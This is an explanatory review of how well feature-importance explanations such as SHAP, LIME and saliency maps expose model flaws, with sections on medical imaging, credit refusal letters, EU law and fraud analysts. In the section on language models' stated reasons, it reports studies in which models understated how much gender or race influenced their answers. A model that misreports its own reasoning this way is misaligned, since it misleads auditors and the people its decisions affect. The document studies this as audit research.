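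Instead of supplying an explanation, a company can also prove a statistic that the auditor wants, such as the difference in approval rates between two groups, which SHAP and LIME explanations don't give. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes a method in which the company and the auditors publicly select one sample of people, the company runs its model once on everyone in the sample, and each auditor then verifies the claimed statistics with far fewer runs. To catch an error of size $g$, the sample must grow as $1/g^2$, but the number of runs each auditor needs grows only as $1/g$. Ignoring constant factors, catching an error of 1 percentage point takes a sample of about 10,000 people and about 100 runs per auditor.

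## Whether the scores reveal known flaws

Even an auditor who is certain that an explanation came from the bank's model may not know whether it would have revealed a flaw. To test this, researchers create a flaw by training a model to depend on a cue they control, then check whether the cue stands out in the importance scores. Importance scores have also helped researchers find flaws that nobody planted, mostly in real medical models.

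### A hospital tag on an X-ray

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who has to decide whether to approve a neural network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. She doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the images. To recreate her situation, they trained networks to estimate age from hand X-rays, assess arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognise dog breeds. In each task, they added a cue to the training images of only one class, such as children before puberty. The cue was the text tag "MGH", vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

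Training on marked images doesn't guarantee that a network uses the mark, so they measured its effect. They took images that had no cue and that the network $f$ did not put in the marked class $c$, added the cue, and counted how many moved into that class:

$$\text{spurious score} = \Pr\bigl[f(x \text{ with cue}) = c \mid f(x) \neq c\bigr]$$

They called a network flawed if this score was above 0.85, and sound if it was below 0.1 for every class and all three cues. Anyone who knows which cue to test and can run the network can do this check without an explanation method, so importance scores are mainly useful when the auditor doesn't know which cue to try.

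For each network, they then calculated maps that score the importance of every pixel. They used plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, a variant of gradients that keeps only positive signals as it works back through the network. They compared each map of a tagged image with an ideal map that marked only the tag, using a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

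| Method | Hand: flawed | Hand: sound | Knee: flawed | Knee: sound | Dogs: flawed | Dogs: sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

An auditor has to tell flawed networks from sound ones, but the maps mark the tag almost as clearly in the sound networks, which ignore it, as in the flawed ones. On the dog photographs, plain gradients marked it more clearly in the sound network. *Feature salience* (2026), which used watermarks and changes in lightness, offers a reason: explanations depend on how salient a feature is rather than on how much information it gives the model about the task.

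Adebayo and colleagues also compared flawed and sound networks on images without the tag, which may be all the engineer has. The similarity between the two networks' maps was fairly high with guided backpropagation (0.64 to 0.75) but only 0.32 to 0.42 with the other methods. That difference wouldn't help the engineer much, because she has no sound network to compare hers with, and a map of an untagged X-ray can't mark a tag that isn't there. If 2% of a hospital's X-rays carry a tag, an auditor who inspects maps of 50 random X-rays has a 36% chance of seeing no tagged image. The auditor would need to inspect 149 maps to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

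A network's reliance on the blurred background was harder to detect than its reliance on the tag. All four methods did poorly at showing it, even when the researchers knew the blur was there.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog-breed network for use. People who saw only the predictions gave the flawed network a median rating of 4. People who saw SmoothGrad maps gave it a median of 3, whether or not they knew about the possible cues, and gave the sound network a 4. The maps made people somewhat more doubtful about the flawed network, but not enough to reject it. The only group with a median below 3 knew about the possible cues and used TCAV, a method that scores concepts the user has to define in advance.

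### Cues that a network has to use

A tagged X-ray of a child's hand also shows a child's bones. A network could use both the tag and the bones, so it is not entirely clear what a correct map would look like. The earlier *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) compared explanations between pairs of models that should rely on a feature to different degrees, and found some methods more prone to false positives. But it has a similar weakness, because when an object and its background both predict the label, a model may be using only one of them.

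*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) removes doubt about which feature a network uses by making the original image useless for predicting the label. The researchers took photographs of two similar bird species and reassigned the labels by coin toss. They then altered every image with a positive label by adding a watermark or noise, blurring it, or changing its brightness or hue. The birds no longer predict the label, so a network that is right 95% of the time must be using the alteration. If each label instead keeps its original value with probability $r$, a network that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$.

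Of 100 networks trained on coin-toss labels, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. If $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$ and $F$ is the altered region, the region's share of the total should be close to 1:

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|} \approx 1$$

Zhou and colleagues tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME, SHAP and GradCAM, which builds a map from a network's inner layers. None consistently gave the altered region nearly all of the importance. SHAP did best. When the altered region covered 40% of the image, SHAP gave it 69% of the total importance on average, compared with 40% for random scores. The average pixel inside the region therefore got over three times the importance of one outside, a difference a person might well notice. But the result depended strongly on the kind of alteration.

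The maps often showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence, although a network can use the absence to recognise the other class. The maps could therefore mislead an auditor about the negative predictions. The methods also did not reliably show faint alterations. People can often find an obvious watermark by looking at the images, so they most need help with faint cues.

Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on beer reviews. They gave the reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The network learned to use the articles and was over 97% accurate. Some researchers read attention weights, which are numbers inside the network, as importance scores. Articles received 8.6% of the total attention weight but made up 7.9% of the words, so someone reading the weights would have had almost no hint that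 the network relied on them.

More recent work on image models hasn't overturned these results. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, report that conventional methods fail to expose shortcuts based on small patches in the images. Their alternative does reveal such patches by linking a prediction to specific regions of specific training images, but an auditor needs the training data to use it.

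An auditor with access to a network's parameters can at least check whether a saliency map depends on what the network learned. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) replaces the parameters in the network's final layers with random numbers and compares the maps before and after. A map that hardly changes reflects the picture more than the network's training.

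### COVID-19 networks that used markers on X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several research groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way on similar data. All 112,120 negative images came from one American hospital, while the 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites. Any consistent difference between the two sources would therefore predict the diagnosis.

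The networks first showed a problem in a test that used no explanations, where they lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler networks had the same problem. The drop persisted when the researchers counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so a difference in how the hospitals defined a case didn't cause it.

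DeGrave and colleagues then made importance maps with a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images. Some maps marked the lungs, and many marked arrows, the edges of the image, the diaphragm, the outline of the heart, or the letters that label the body's left or right side.

To test the effect of the letters, they swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The negative image's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. The positive image's log odds fell by 5.63, which divides the odds by about 280. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None caused as large a fall, and only four caused a larger rise. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of a negative image, where shoulders tended to appear in positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700. These figures come from individual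 images, so they show that such cues can decide a prediction, but not how often this happens.

The researchers could have found the letters without the maps. Averaging all the images from each source shows that the letters differ, although this reveals only what a network could have used. The researchers also trained a separate network to make negative X-rays look positive, and it often altered the letters and the image borders. The maps added a link between these possible cues and the particular networks under examination, which helped the researchers choose which edits to try.

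The maps also drew attention to the patients' positions, a cue that the test on outside data could have missed. Positions differed between positive and negative images in the Spanish data too, so a network that used position would keep some of its accuracy there. An auditor who relied on outside data alone might take that accuracy as evidence that the network had learned medically relevant features.

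*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) points out that the maps marked the letters in the same way as cloudy areas of the lung, so they didn't show which feature was spurious. The researchers could tell that the letters were spurious because they knew how radiologists diagnose COVID-19. An auditor without that knowledge might accept a shortcut as a medical discovery.

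Maps leave more doubt when no experiment follows them up. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* found that maps consistently marked relevant parts of the lungs but also marked heart-monitor wires, breathing tubes and written annotations, which it describes as possible shortcuts. Editing the tubes out of the images would show whether the tubes affected the predictions. *From Explainable to Explained AI* (2025) argues that an importance map is only a measurement, and that researchers rarely test the explanations they base on it.

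### Words that gave away a discharge

Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, used SHAP to repair a model as well as examine it. Their language model used clinical notes from 1,956 hospital stays for spine surgery to predict whether the patient would go home the next day, which happened in 438 of the stays. Notes from the day of surgery can already contain the staff's discharge plans, such as "anticipate discharge tomorrow". A model that repeats those plans looks accurate without having learned anything about who is fit to leave.

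SHAP gave high scores to words such as "discharge" and its abbreviation "dc". The researchers masked high-scoring discharge terms in the training notes, trained a second model of the same kind, and tested both models on unaltered notes.

| Measure | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ranking a next-day patient above another patient (AUROC) | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Share of next-day predictions that were right | 0.61 | 0.66 |
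| Share of next-day patients found | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Mean squared error of the probabilities | 0.093 | 0.071 |

The retrained model found fewer of the next-day patients, but its probabilities were closer to what happened. Both results are consistent with the model relying less on the giveaway words, which were still in the test notes.

It isn't clear how much SHAP contributed. The researchers masked a word only if it had a high score and was already on their list of discharge terms, so the scores could shorten the list but never add to it. Masking the whole list without calculating scores might have worked just as well. The researchers also acknowledge that they didn't compare their method with masking random words, so masking of any kind might have improved the probabilities.

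Masking probably leaves some of the leak in place. In the paper's example, it turns "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled" into a sentence that still begins "Likely home". A conventional model that used only coded records, such as procedures and demographics, outperformed both versions, with an AUROC of 0.95 and a squared error of 0.042. For this task, a hospital could have avoided the leaking words by leaving out the notes.

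### Explanations that fit some groups better

An explanation method may describe a model well for most people but badly for one group. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested LIME for this problem in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*. LIME fits a simple model around each person, and they measured its fidelity, which is how often the simple model gives the same decision as the original model. The table shows the differences in fidelity for neural networks, in percentage points.

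| Prediction and groups | Average fidelity minus the worst group's | Mean difference between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000, by sex | 6.9 | 20.6 |
| Law student passes the bar, by race (five groups) | 21.4 | 12.2 |
| Patient dies in intensive care, by sex | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Defendant reoffends, by race (two groups) | 0.9 | 2.4 |

For logistic regression, which is much closer to the straight lines that LIME fits, none of these differences exceeded 2.4 points.

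A shortage of records doesn't explain the gap in the income data, because the explanations were much worse for men, the larger group. With two groups, the average fidelity minus the worst group's fidelity equals the difference between the groups times the better-served group's share of the records. Here the first difference, 6.9, is about a third of the second, 20.6, so women make up about a third of the records and men about two-thirds. Balagopalan and colleagues also note that the worst-served group isn't always a minority, and that differences remained when they trained the original models on equal numbers from each group.

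A further test on the intensive-care data used only ten features that carried almost no information about sex. The differences in fidelity between groups then fell to at most 0.6 points for two other kinds of simple model. This suggests the differences arise partly because groups have different combinations of feature values, and a simple model may fit some combinations better than others. The evidence is limited, though, because the original model in this test predicted death for only about 3% of patients, which makes it easy for a simple model to match its predictions.

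Small groups are still a problem for auditors. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that medical data are often scarce and may underrepresent patients without the shortcut. Those patients' cases would show that the shortcut fails.

Measuring fidelity for a small group is also difficult. The study kept a tenth of the 20,427 students in the law school data for testing, so a group that makes up 1% of the students would have about 20 people in the test set. If the explanations agreed with the model for 80% of them, the margin of error would be about 17 points either way.

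SHAP showed no difference between groups when it used every feature, but only because its scores always add up to the model's prediction. When the researchers limited the number of features, as designers often do to keep explanations readable, SHAP showed differences too.

These differences also affect audits for discrimination, if the auditor measures approval rates on a simple stand-in for the bank's model. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that

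$$\text{gap}_{\text{stand-in}} - \text{gap}_{\text{model}} = \bar e_1 - \bar e_0$$

where each gap is group 1's approval rate minus group 0's, and $\bar e_1$ and $\bar e_0$ are the stand-in's average errors for the two groups. Say the bank approves 60% of men and 50% of women. If the stand-in's rate is 2 points too low for men and 4 points too high for women, it shows 58% and 54%, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 4.

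Errors in opposite directions can cancel out within a group. In the income data, LIME's average errors for men and women differed by only 0.8 points, despite the 20.6-point difference in fidelity. A regulator could therefore get a nearly correct gap between the groups from explanations that are wrong about many individual men.

### The reasons language models give

A language model can state reasons for its decisions, and auditors can compare those reasons with measured feature importance. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for LendingClub loans in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*. They gave three small language models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the 21 features of each loan and asked for the probability of repayment. Computing SHAP scores for 250 loans took about 110,000 runs of each model, even with only four random orders of the features and five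 reference cases.

The researchers also prompted each model to classify each feature's effect on an application as positive, negative or absent. All three classified a high debt-to-income ratio as negative. The SHAP scores agreed for two of the models, but for Gemma-2-9B, high ratios appeared to raise the predicted chance of repayment. The classifications and the scores agreed for LendingClub's own risk grade.

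This comparison is weaker than it looks because the question about each feature didn't mention a particular applicant or prediction, so a model could answer it from general knowledge about lending. Agreement therefore doesn't show that the model can report on its own decisions. SHAP may also have been wrong about Gemma. For LightGBM, the conventional model in the study, SHAP showed higher interest rates raising the chance of repayment, an odd result that may reflect the close link between interest rates and risk grades. Raising the debt ratio in actual applications and running Gemma again would be a more direct test.

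Zhang and colleagues tested stated reasons in that way. Five commercial language models answered 800 questions and rated the influence of each part of a question from 0 to 1. The table gives the average squared difference between a part's rating and the share of changes to that part that altered the answer:

| Type of question | Mean squared difference |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems | 0.035 |
| Questions that combine several paragraphs | 0.217 |
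| Questions about social stereotypes | 0.291 |
| Yes-or-no questions that need unstated reasoning steps | 0.542 |

A model that rated every part 0.5 would never score worse than 0.25. On the last two types of question, the five models' reports were less accurate than that on average, although one model did well on the yes-or-no questions.

On the questions about stereotypes, the models often understated the influence of identity, such as gender or race. In one example, Helen does badly on difficult maths questions in a job interview and John does well. When asked who is good at maths, the model answered John and rated the influence of gender at 0, but its answer changed when the researchers altered gender.

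Zhang and colleagues treat this as a hidden use of gender, which it may be. But if the change swapped the two people's names, the text would say that Helen had done well, and an unbiased model should also give a different answer. The measured influence of individual factors also shifted noticeably when the researchers worded the changes differently. An auditor can learn how the model responds to an intervention, but still has to choose a change that would not affect a fair decision.

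An auditor who tested only the factors a model names would miss such understatement, so a protected attribute needs testing whatever the model reports.

### Using scores as leads or as clearance

A high importance score is a useful lead if the auditor can test it directly. DeGrave and colleagues could tolerate some false leads because swapping part of an image is easy and would show if that part made no difference to the model's output. Auditors also don't have to study maps one at a time, because a method called SpRAy groups the maps of many images, which makes it easier to spot a cluster where the model relies on the same corner of each image.

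Clearing a model because of a low score is riskier, since a mistake leaves a flawed model in use. A low score is evidence that a model doesn't use a cue only if the method would probably have given the cue a high score in a model that did. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing this with a "dry run", in which developers train models that must use a known cue and check that the explanation method highlights it. The hospital tag got high scores in sound networks, which is a good reason to include sound models in the dry run as well.

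The effect on an auditor's conclusion is easy to calculate. If one in five models of this type relies on a hospital tag, two possible results of a dry run would have these consequences:

| Flawed models flagged | Sound models flagged | Chance of a flaw after a high score | Chance of a flaw after a low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 69% | 3% |
| 50% | 40% | 24% | 17% |

With the first result, a low score could reasonably support clearance. With the second, a low score barely changes the auditor's initial 20% estimate, and a high score is also weak evidence of a flaw. Showing with 95% confidence that a method misses fewer than 5% of such flaws would require it to flag all of 59 planted ones.

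A successful dry run supports clearance only for similar cues and similar models. A method that finds text tags may not find blurred backgrounds. The auditor must also calculate the scores on images that contain the cue, for the class that the cue predicts. If the explanations are less accurate for some groups, the auditor needs the rates for each group. Even then, the result describes average performance and doesn't guarantee that the method works for every model. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues rules out such a guarantee for SHAP and integrated gradients. Outside auditors may be unable to train comparable models for a dry run.

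The bank's model has only six features, so an auditor with query access can test the branch code directly by changing it in real applications, without relying on a low score. An auditor can test a hospital tag the same way once somebody has thought of it. Scores are more useful as leads for images and text, where nobody can list every possible cue. But auditors can only plant cues they have imagined, so a dry run can't show that a low score rules out unknown ones.

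## How lenders, clinicians and regulators use the scores

Lenders in the United States must give reasons to the people they refuse, whether or not anyone has shown that their method for identifying those reasons is accurate. Many take the reasons from SHAP or LIME rankings. Fraud teams and hospitals show similar scores to staff who decide whether to follow a model's prediction, so the scores can affect people even when no auditor sees them.

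### How a ranking becomes a refusal letter

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires US lenders to tell refused applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision, in a letter called an adverse action notice. Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, list three purposes of the letter: to reveal the use of a protected characteristic, to let people correct false information, and to show them how to get approved in future. One list of reasons may not serve all three. For example, an applicant whose file contains someone else's missed payment needs to see "missed payment" on the list, while an applicant who did miss a payment may gain more from hearing about something they can still change.

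*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023) describes how lenders produce the letters that tell applicants why they were refused credit. The lender compares the applicant with a reference group and finds the features that raised the predicted risk most, for example by taking those with the four largest positive SHAP scores. It then translates each feature into a reason code, a standard phrase such as "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested". Several features can share a code, and an applicant scored by a model with 500 features may receive only four short phrases. Importance methods can't find reasons that lie outside the model, such as a rule that refuses anyone with a recorded bankruptcy.

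Federal guidance gives lenders some choice of reference group. They can compare an applicant with the average applicant, or with applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark. Suppose a model adds 1 point of risk for every 100 in monthly debt payments and 3 points for each late payment. A refused applicant pays 1,200 a month on debts and has paid late twice.

| Reference group | Average debt payments | Average late payments | Score for debt | Score for late payments |
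|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 700 | 1 | +5 | +3 |
| Applicants just above the pass mark | 1,100 | 0.5 | +1 | +4.5 |

Debt is the main reason in the first row, and late payments are the main reason in the second. The guidance permits both comparisons, so an auditor can't judge whether the letter gives the right main reason without knowing which comparison group the lender used.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) addressed complex models in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). According to Blattner and Spiess, the agency reminded lenders to validate the accuracy of any explanation method that only approximates the model, but did not specify how. It withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). America's Credit Unions, in *Withdrawn!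 Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, quotes the notice as calling the withdrawal "not necessarily final", though the agency should not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime.

The agency's withdrawn guidance had explicitly warned lenders to check the software that produces their reasons. The Act still requires lenders to give principal reasons, and a lender that sends a false one can't defend it by blaming the software. A SHAP ranking can help a lender meet this duty, but the lender still has to choose a defensible reference group, translate the features accurately and add any reasons that came from outside the model.

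### Tests of explanation tools on credit models

Blattner and Spiess tested how well such rankings work, in a project run by FinRegLab, a US nonprofit research centre. They used credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017 to train a logistic regression with about 40 features and more complex models with several hundred. They selected 3,000 applicants whose predicted probability of default was above 10% and treated them as refused. Five companies that sell explanation tools each named four features behind every refusal. The researchers also tested four open-source versions of SHAP and LIME.

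Nobody knew the true reasons, so the researchers used two indirect tests. In the first, they looked for another applicant with nearly the same values on the four named features and checked whether the model would accept that person. If it often did, something other than the four features must have mattered. In the second, they improved the applicant's values on the four features and ran the model again. For comparison, they repeated both tests with four features picked at random.

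| How the four features were chosen | Similar applicants accepted, complex models | Similar applicants accepted, logistic regression | Refusals reversed, complex models | Refusals reversed, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest positive SHAP scores | 4% | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 18% | 3% | 16% |
| At random | 33% | 27% | 2% | 2% |

On the complex models, SHAP did far better than chance, while LIME did barely better than chance. LIME reversed more refusals than SHAP on the logistic regression, which suits its linear approximations better. Whether a tool considered the sign of a score also made a large difference. Two other SHAP tools ranked features only by the size of the score, and for these the model accepted 15% to 24% of the similar applicants. A feature with a large negative score counts in the applicant's favour, so it can't be a reason for refusal.

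These results are good evidence that positive SHAP scores carry information about why a model refused someone, but weaker evidence that the model used the named features. For the lender in whose data the protected attribute A always equals the district Z, a list that names Z passes the similar-applicant test even if the model uses only A. Improving the features is a more direct check. Improving SHAP's four features lowered the predicted risk by more than improving their four closest correlates did, but the effect was small, about 4 percentage points on average in the complex models, because these models spread their weight over hundreds of features.

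Different tools also gave different reasons for the same applicant. For the logistic regression, two SHAP tools agreed on an average of 2.4 of the four features. For the complex models they agreed on 1.3, and two LIME tools agreed on only 0.3. Some of this disagreement is harmless, because one tool might list mortgage payments 30 days late and another those 60 days late, and a letter would use the same phrase for both. When the researchers grouped the features into 14 broader categories, agreement between SHAP tools on the complex models rose to 1.8 out of four. Two lenders with the same complex model and slightly different software could still send letters that differ in more than half of their reasons.

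The researchers also asked companies for a realistic path to approval within a year, preferably with no more than four changes. On average, the suggestions would have gotten 80% of applicants approved by the logistic regression. For the two complex models, they would have gotten 36% and 27% approved, even though they averaged 62 and 137 changes per person. The most successful tool would have gotten 98% of applicants approved by one of the complex models, but only by proposing an average of 235 changes each. Many of the 3,000 applicants were far above the 10% limit, so the task was harder than it would be for people who just missed it.

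For roughly a third of applicants, a company's path to approval had no feature in common with the reasons it had given for the refusal. This mismatch isn't necessarily an error, because a bankruptcy five years ago can be the main reason for a refusal even though the applicant can't change it.

Lenders also use importance scores for fairness checks. Traditionally, they look for the features that contribute most to a gap between groups, then drop or adjust them. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) reports that dropping a few such features made the models less accurate and hardly any fairer, even though some tools had correctly identified features linked to the gap. Automated searches that trained many alternative models found better combinations of accuracy and fairness, probably because they took more features into account.

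Bank supervisors also want to know whether a model relies on sensible relationships and will keep working when conditions change. Blattner and Spiess found that some tools could account for much of the change in a model's predictions on data from a later period, while others did no better than random features. No tool was best at every task, so a bank that has validated a tool for refusal letters has to test it again before using it to monitor the model.

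### Reasons that offer no way to approval

Cheon and colleagues examined the letters from the applicant's perspective. In one of their examples, an XGBoost model rejects an applicant, and SHAP ranks past late payments, the share of available credit in use, age, and number of dependants as the top four reasons. The researchers treat all of these except credit use as things the applicant can't change, and no change to credit use alone would reverse the decision. Changing income or the number of credit lines would reverse it, but neither is in SHAP's top four.

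A small invented data set in their paper shows how this can happen even with a very simple model. Each of 160 people is either under 60 or older, and either has savings of at least 60,000 or doesn't. Most people in three of the four groups failed to repay, so the most accurate model approves only the younger people with savings:

| | Lower savings | Savings of at least 60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | Refuse (50 people) | Approve (40) |
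| 60 or older | Refuse (30) | Refuse (40) |

With everyone in the data as the baseline, the model's average output is 0.25, since it approves 40 of the 160 people. For an older applicant with lower savings, fixing either age or savings at the applicant's value lowers the average to 0, and fixing the other as well changes nothing. Age and savings therefore get a SHAP score of −0.125 each. A letter based on these scores would cite low savings, even though the model would refuse this applicant however much they saved.

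To find features that would help, Cheon and colleagues propose a responsiveness score. It is the share of possible changes to one feature that would lead to approval:

$$\mu_j(x) = \Pr\bigl[f(x') = \text{approve} \mid x' \in R_j(x)\bigr]$$

The set $R_j(x)$ contains every version of the application that the applicant could reach by changing feature $j$. Rules written in advance define what is reachable. For example, applicants can't change their age at will, a count of late payments must be a whole number, and any increase in the length of the account history must also increase the applicant's age. The software lists or samples the reachable versions and runs the model on each one.

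One applicant in the paper is 24 and has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve the applicant with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores two thirds. Adding a guarantor always leads to approval, so it scores 1. Age scores 0. When the software samples versions of an applicant instead of listing them all, the researchers use 500 per feature. If the model approves none of the 500, they can be 99% confident that it would approve fewer than 1% of the reachable versions.

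The study compared these scores with SHAP and LIME on three public loan datasets, using lists of up to four features. A feature is responsive if some change to it alone would reverse the refusal. The table separates two causes of unhelpful SHAP lists. In some cases no feature was responsive, so any list would have failed. In the rest, at least one feature was responsive, but SHAP's top four included none.

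| Data and model | SHAP lists with no responsive feature | No responsive feature existed | SHAP missed one that existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity credit, logistic regression | 77.3% | 59.0% | 18.3% |
| Home equity credit, XGBoost | 82.3% | 74.7% | 7.6% |
| German Credit, logistic regression | 100.0% | 25.8% | 74.2% |
| German Credit, XGBoost | 99.1% | 31.8% | 67.3% |
| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 46.8% | 27.6% | 19.2% |
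| Give Me Some Credit, XGBoost | 43.3% | 24.0% | 19.3% |

On the home equity data, the models were the main obstacle. XGBoost gave 53% of refused applicants a decision that no combination of permitted changes could reverse. On the German data, most applicants had a useful option, but SHAP's ranking hid it, largely because only 9 of the 36 features can change. Leaving the unchangeable features out of the ranking reduced the share of useless lists there from 100% to 65% for logistic regression. On the home equity data, the share fell only from 77% to 70%. LIME was usually as bad as SHAP or worse.

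The percentages depend on how the researchers prepared the data. In the main tests, they converted the features into a small number of discrete values. Without this conversion, the share of SHAP explanations for XGBoost with no responsive feature rose from 43% to 72% in the Give Me Some Credit data.

Even a responsive feature can mislead an applicant who doesn't know which way to change it or by how much. One person was using 99% of their available credit. The model would have approved them at 66%, rejected them at 55%, and approved them again below about 50%. Another had a monthly income of 4,100 and could get approval only by earning at least 581 less. A letter that cited "income" would have led this applicant to try to change it in the wrong direction. An auditor would also want to know that the model behaves this way, which repeated runs of the model revealed and the importance score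 did not.

Responsiveness scores have their own weakness because they count all reachable changes equally. Suppose an applicant earns 30,000 and would need 60,000 for approval. If the rules allow incomes up to 90,000, income scores 0.5. If they allow incomes up to a million, it scores 0.97, although doubling one's income is just as hard. Cheon and colleagues suggest weighting changes by how hard they are to make, but then somebody has to set the weights.

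A list of responsive features can also omit the reasons for a refusal. In the first example, the late payments may well have caused the refusal. An applicant whose letter mentioned only income and credit lines would know what to do next but might not know why the lender refused. If the late payments were recorded by mistake, the applicant would never learn there was an error to correct. Lenders could list the reasons and the responsive features under separate headings, and flag the applicants for whom no single change would reverse the refusal.

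### What European law asks for

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right on 27 February 2025 in Case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer in Austria a contract worth 10 euros a month because their credit was inadequate according to an automated assessment.

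The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from their personal data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so a complicated formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

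An importance score doesn't supply the information in the Court's example. The score "debt payments +11" compares the applicant with an average, and Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem rules out inferring the effect of a small change from such a score. The lender can get that information by rerunning the model with lower debts and reporting the result. A ranking of the scores might still help the lender decide which of the applicant's details to discuss.

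Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people affected by certain decisions the right to ask an organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most kinds of high-risk system, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, when a decision based on them has legal or similarly serious effects. SHAP scores describe the model's output, so they provide at most part of this explanation. If a loan officer reviewed the prediction and also considered a letter from the applicant's employer, the explanation has to include the officer's role too.

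Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk systems to provide instructions and to make the systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it properly. It does not prescribe an explanation method. A supplier could include importance scores, but a bank would have trouble interpreting them without the baseline, the sampling method and the known failures.

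The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for both articles. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13. Under that proposal, these requirements would apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027 at the latest.

### Fraud analysts who read the scores

The accuracy of an importance score matters less if the person reading it would make the same decision without it. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested this with 37 people, including five professional fraud analysts. Participants judged cases from five data sets on card fraud, credit, income and maternal health as "risk" or "no risk". They saw the model's risk score and could look up the person's data. In most cases they also saw a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley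 values and short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high".

The software used eight different rules for replacing missing features when it calculated the Shapley values, and sometimes it showed no explanation. Everything else on the screen stayed the same, and the participants didn't know which version they were seeing. After each case they rated their confidence and, if there was an explanation, said whether it was clear or confusing.

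The table gives results for four of the eight versions, from 3,735 reviews. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. The baseline for accuracy and confidence is cases that had no explanation, and the baseline for clarity is the average explanation.

| How missing features were replaced | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| With zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Marginal sampling | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
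| Each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional sampling | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |

None of the eight versions reliably changed accuracy, but three, including conditional sampling, clearly made people more confident. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that this could lead to automation bias, or too much trust in a machine's output. The warning is reasonable, although some versions barely changed confidence.

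The accuracy results are also too imprecise to establish that explanations had no effect. For the version that drew each feature separately, the margin of error runs from an odds ratio of about 0.8 to 1.7. If people were right 80% of the time without an explanation, they could be right anywhere from about 77% to 87% of the time with one. A bank would care about a gain or loss of that size. The study does show that people can become more certain without any detectable improvement in their decisions, which is a good reason not to treat an analyst's confidence as evidence that an explanation works.

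Participants were also much more likely to be wrong when the model was wrong. They may have followed the model's score, or the same cases may have been hard for both. Either way, the explanations didn't enable them to reliably spot the model's mistakes.

The version that people found clearest relies on unrealistic inputs even more than ordinary marginal sampling does. Marginal sampling takes all the missing values from one past borrower, so a replacement income and replacement debts at least belong together. The clearest version takes the income from one borrower and the debts from another. Both methods break the links between the replacement values and the values being kept, but the clearest version also breaks the links among the replacements, so it can produce more combinations that never occur.

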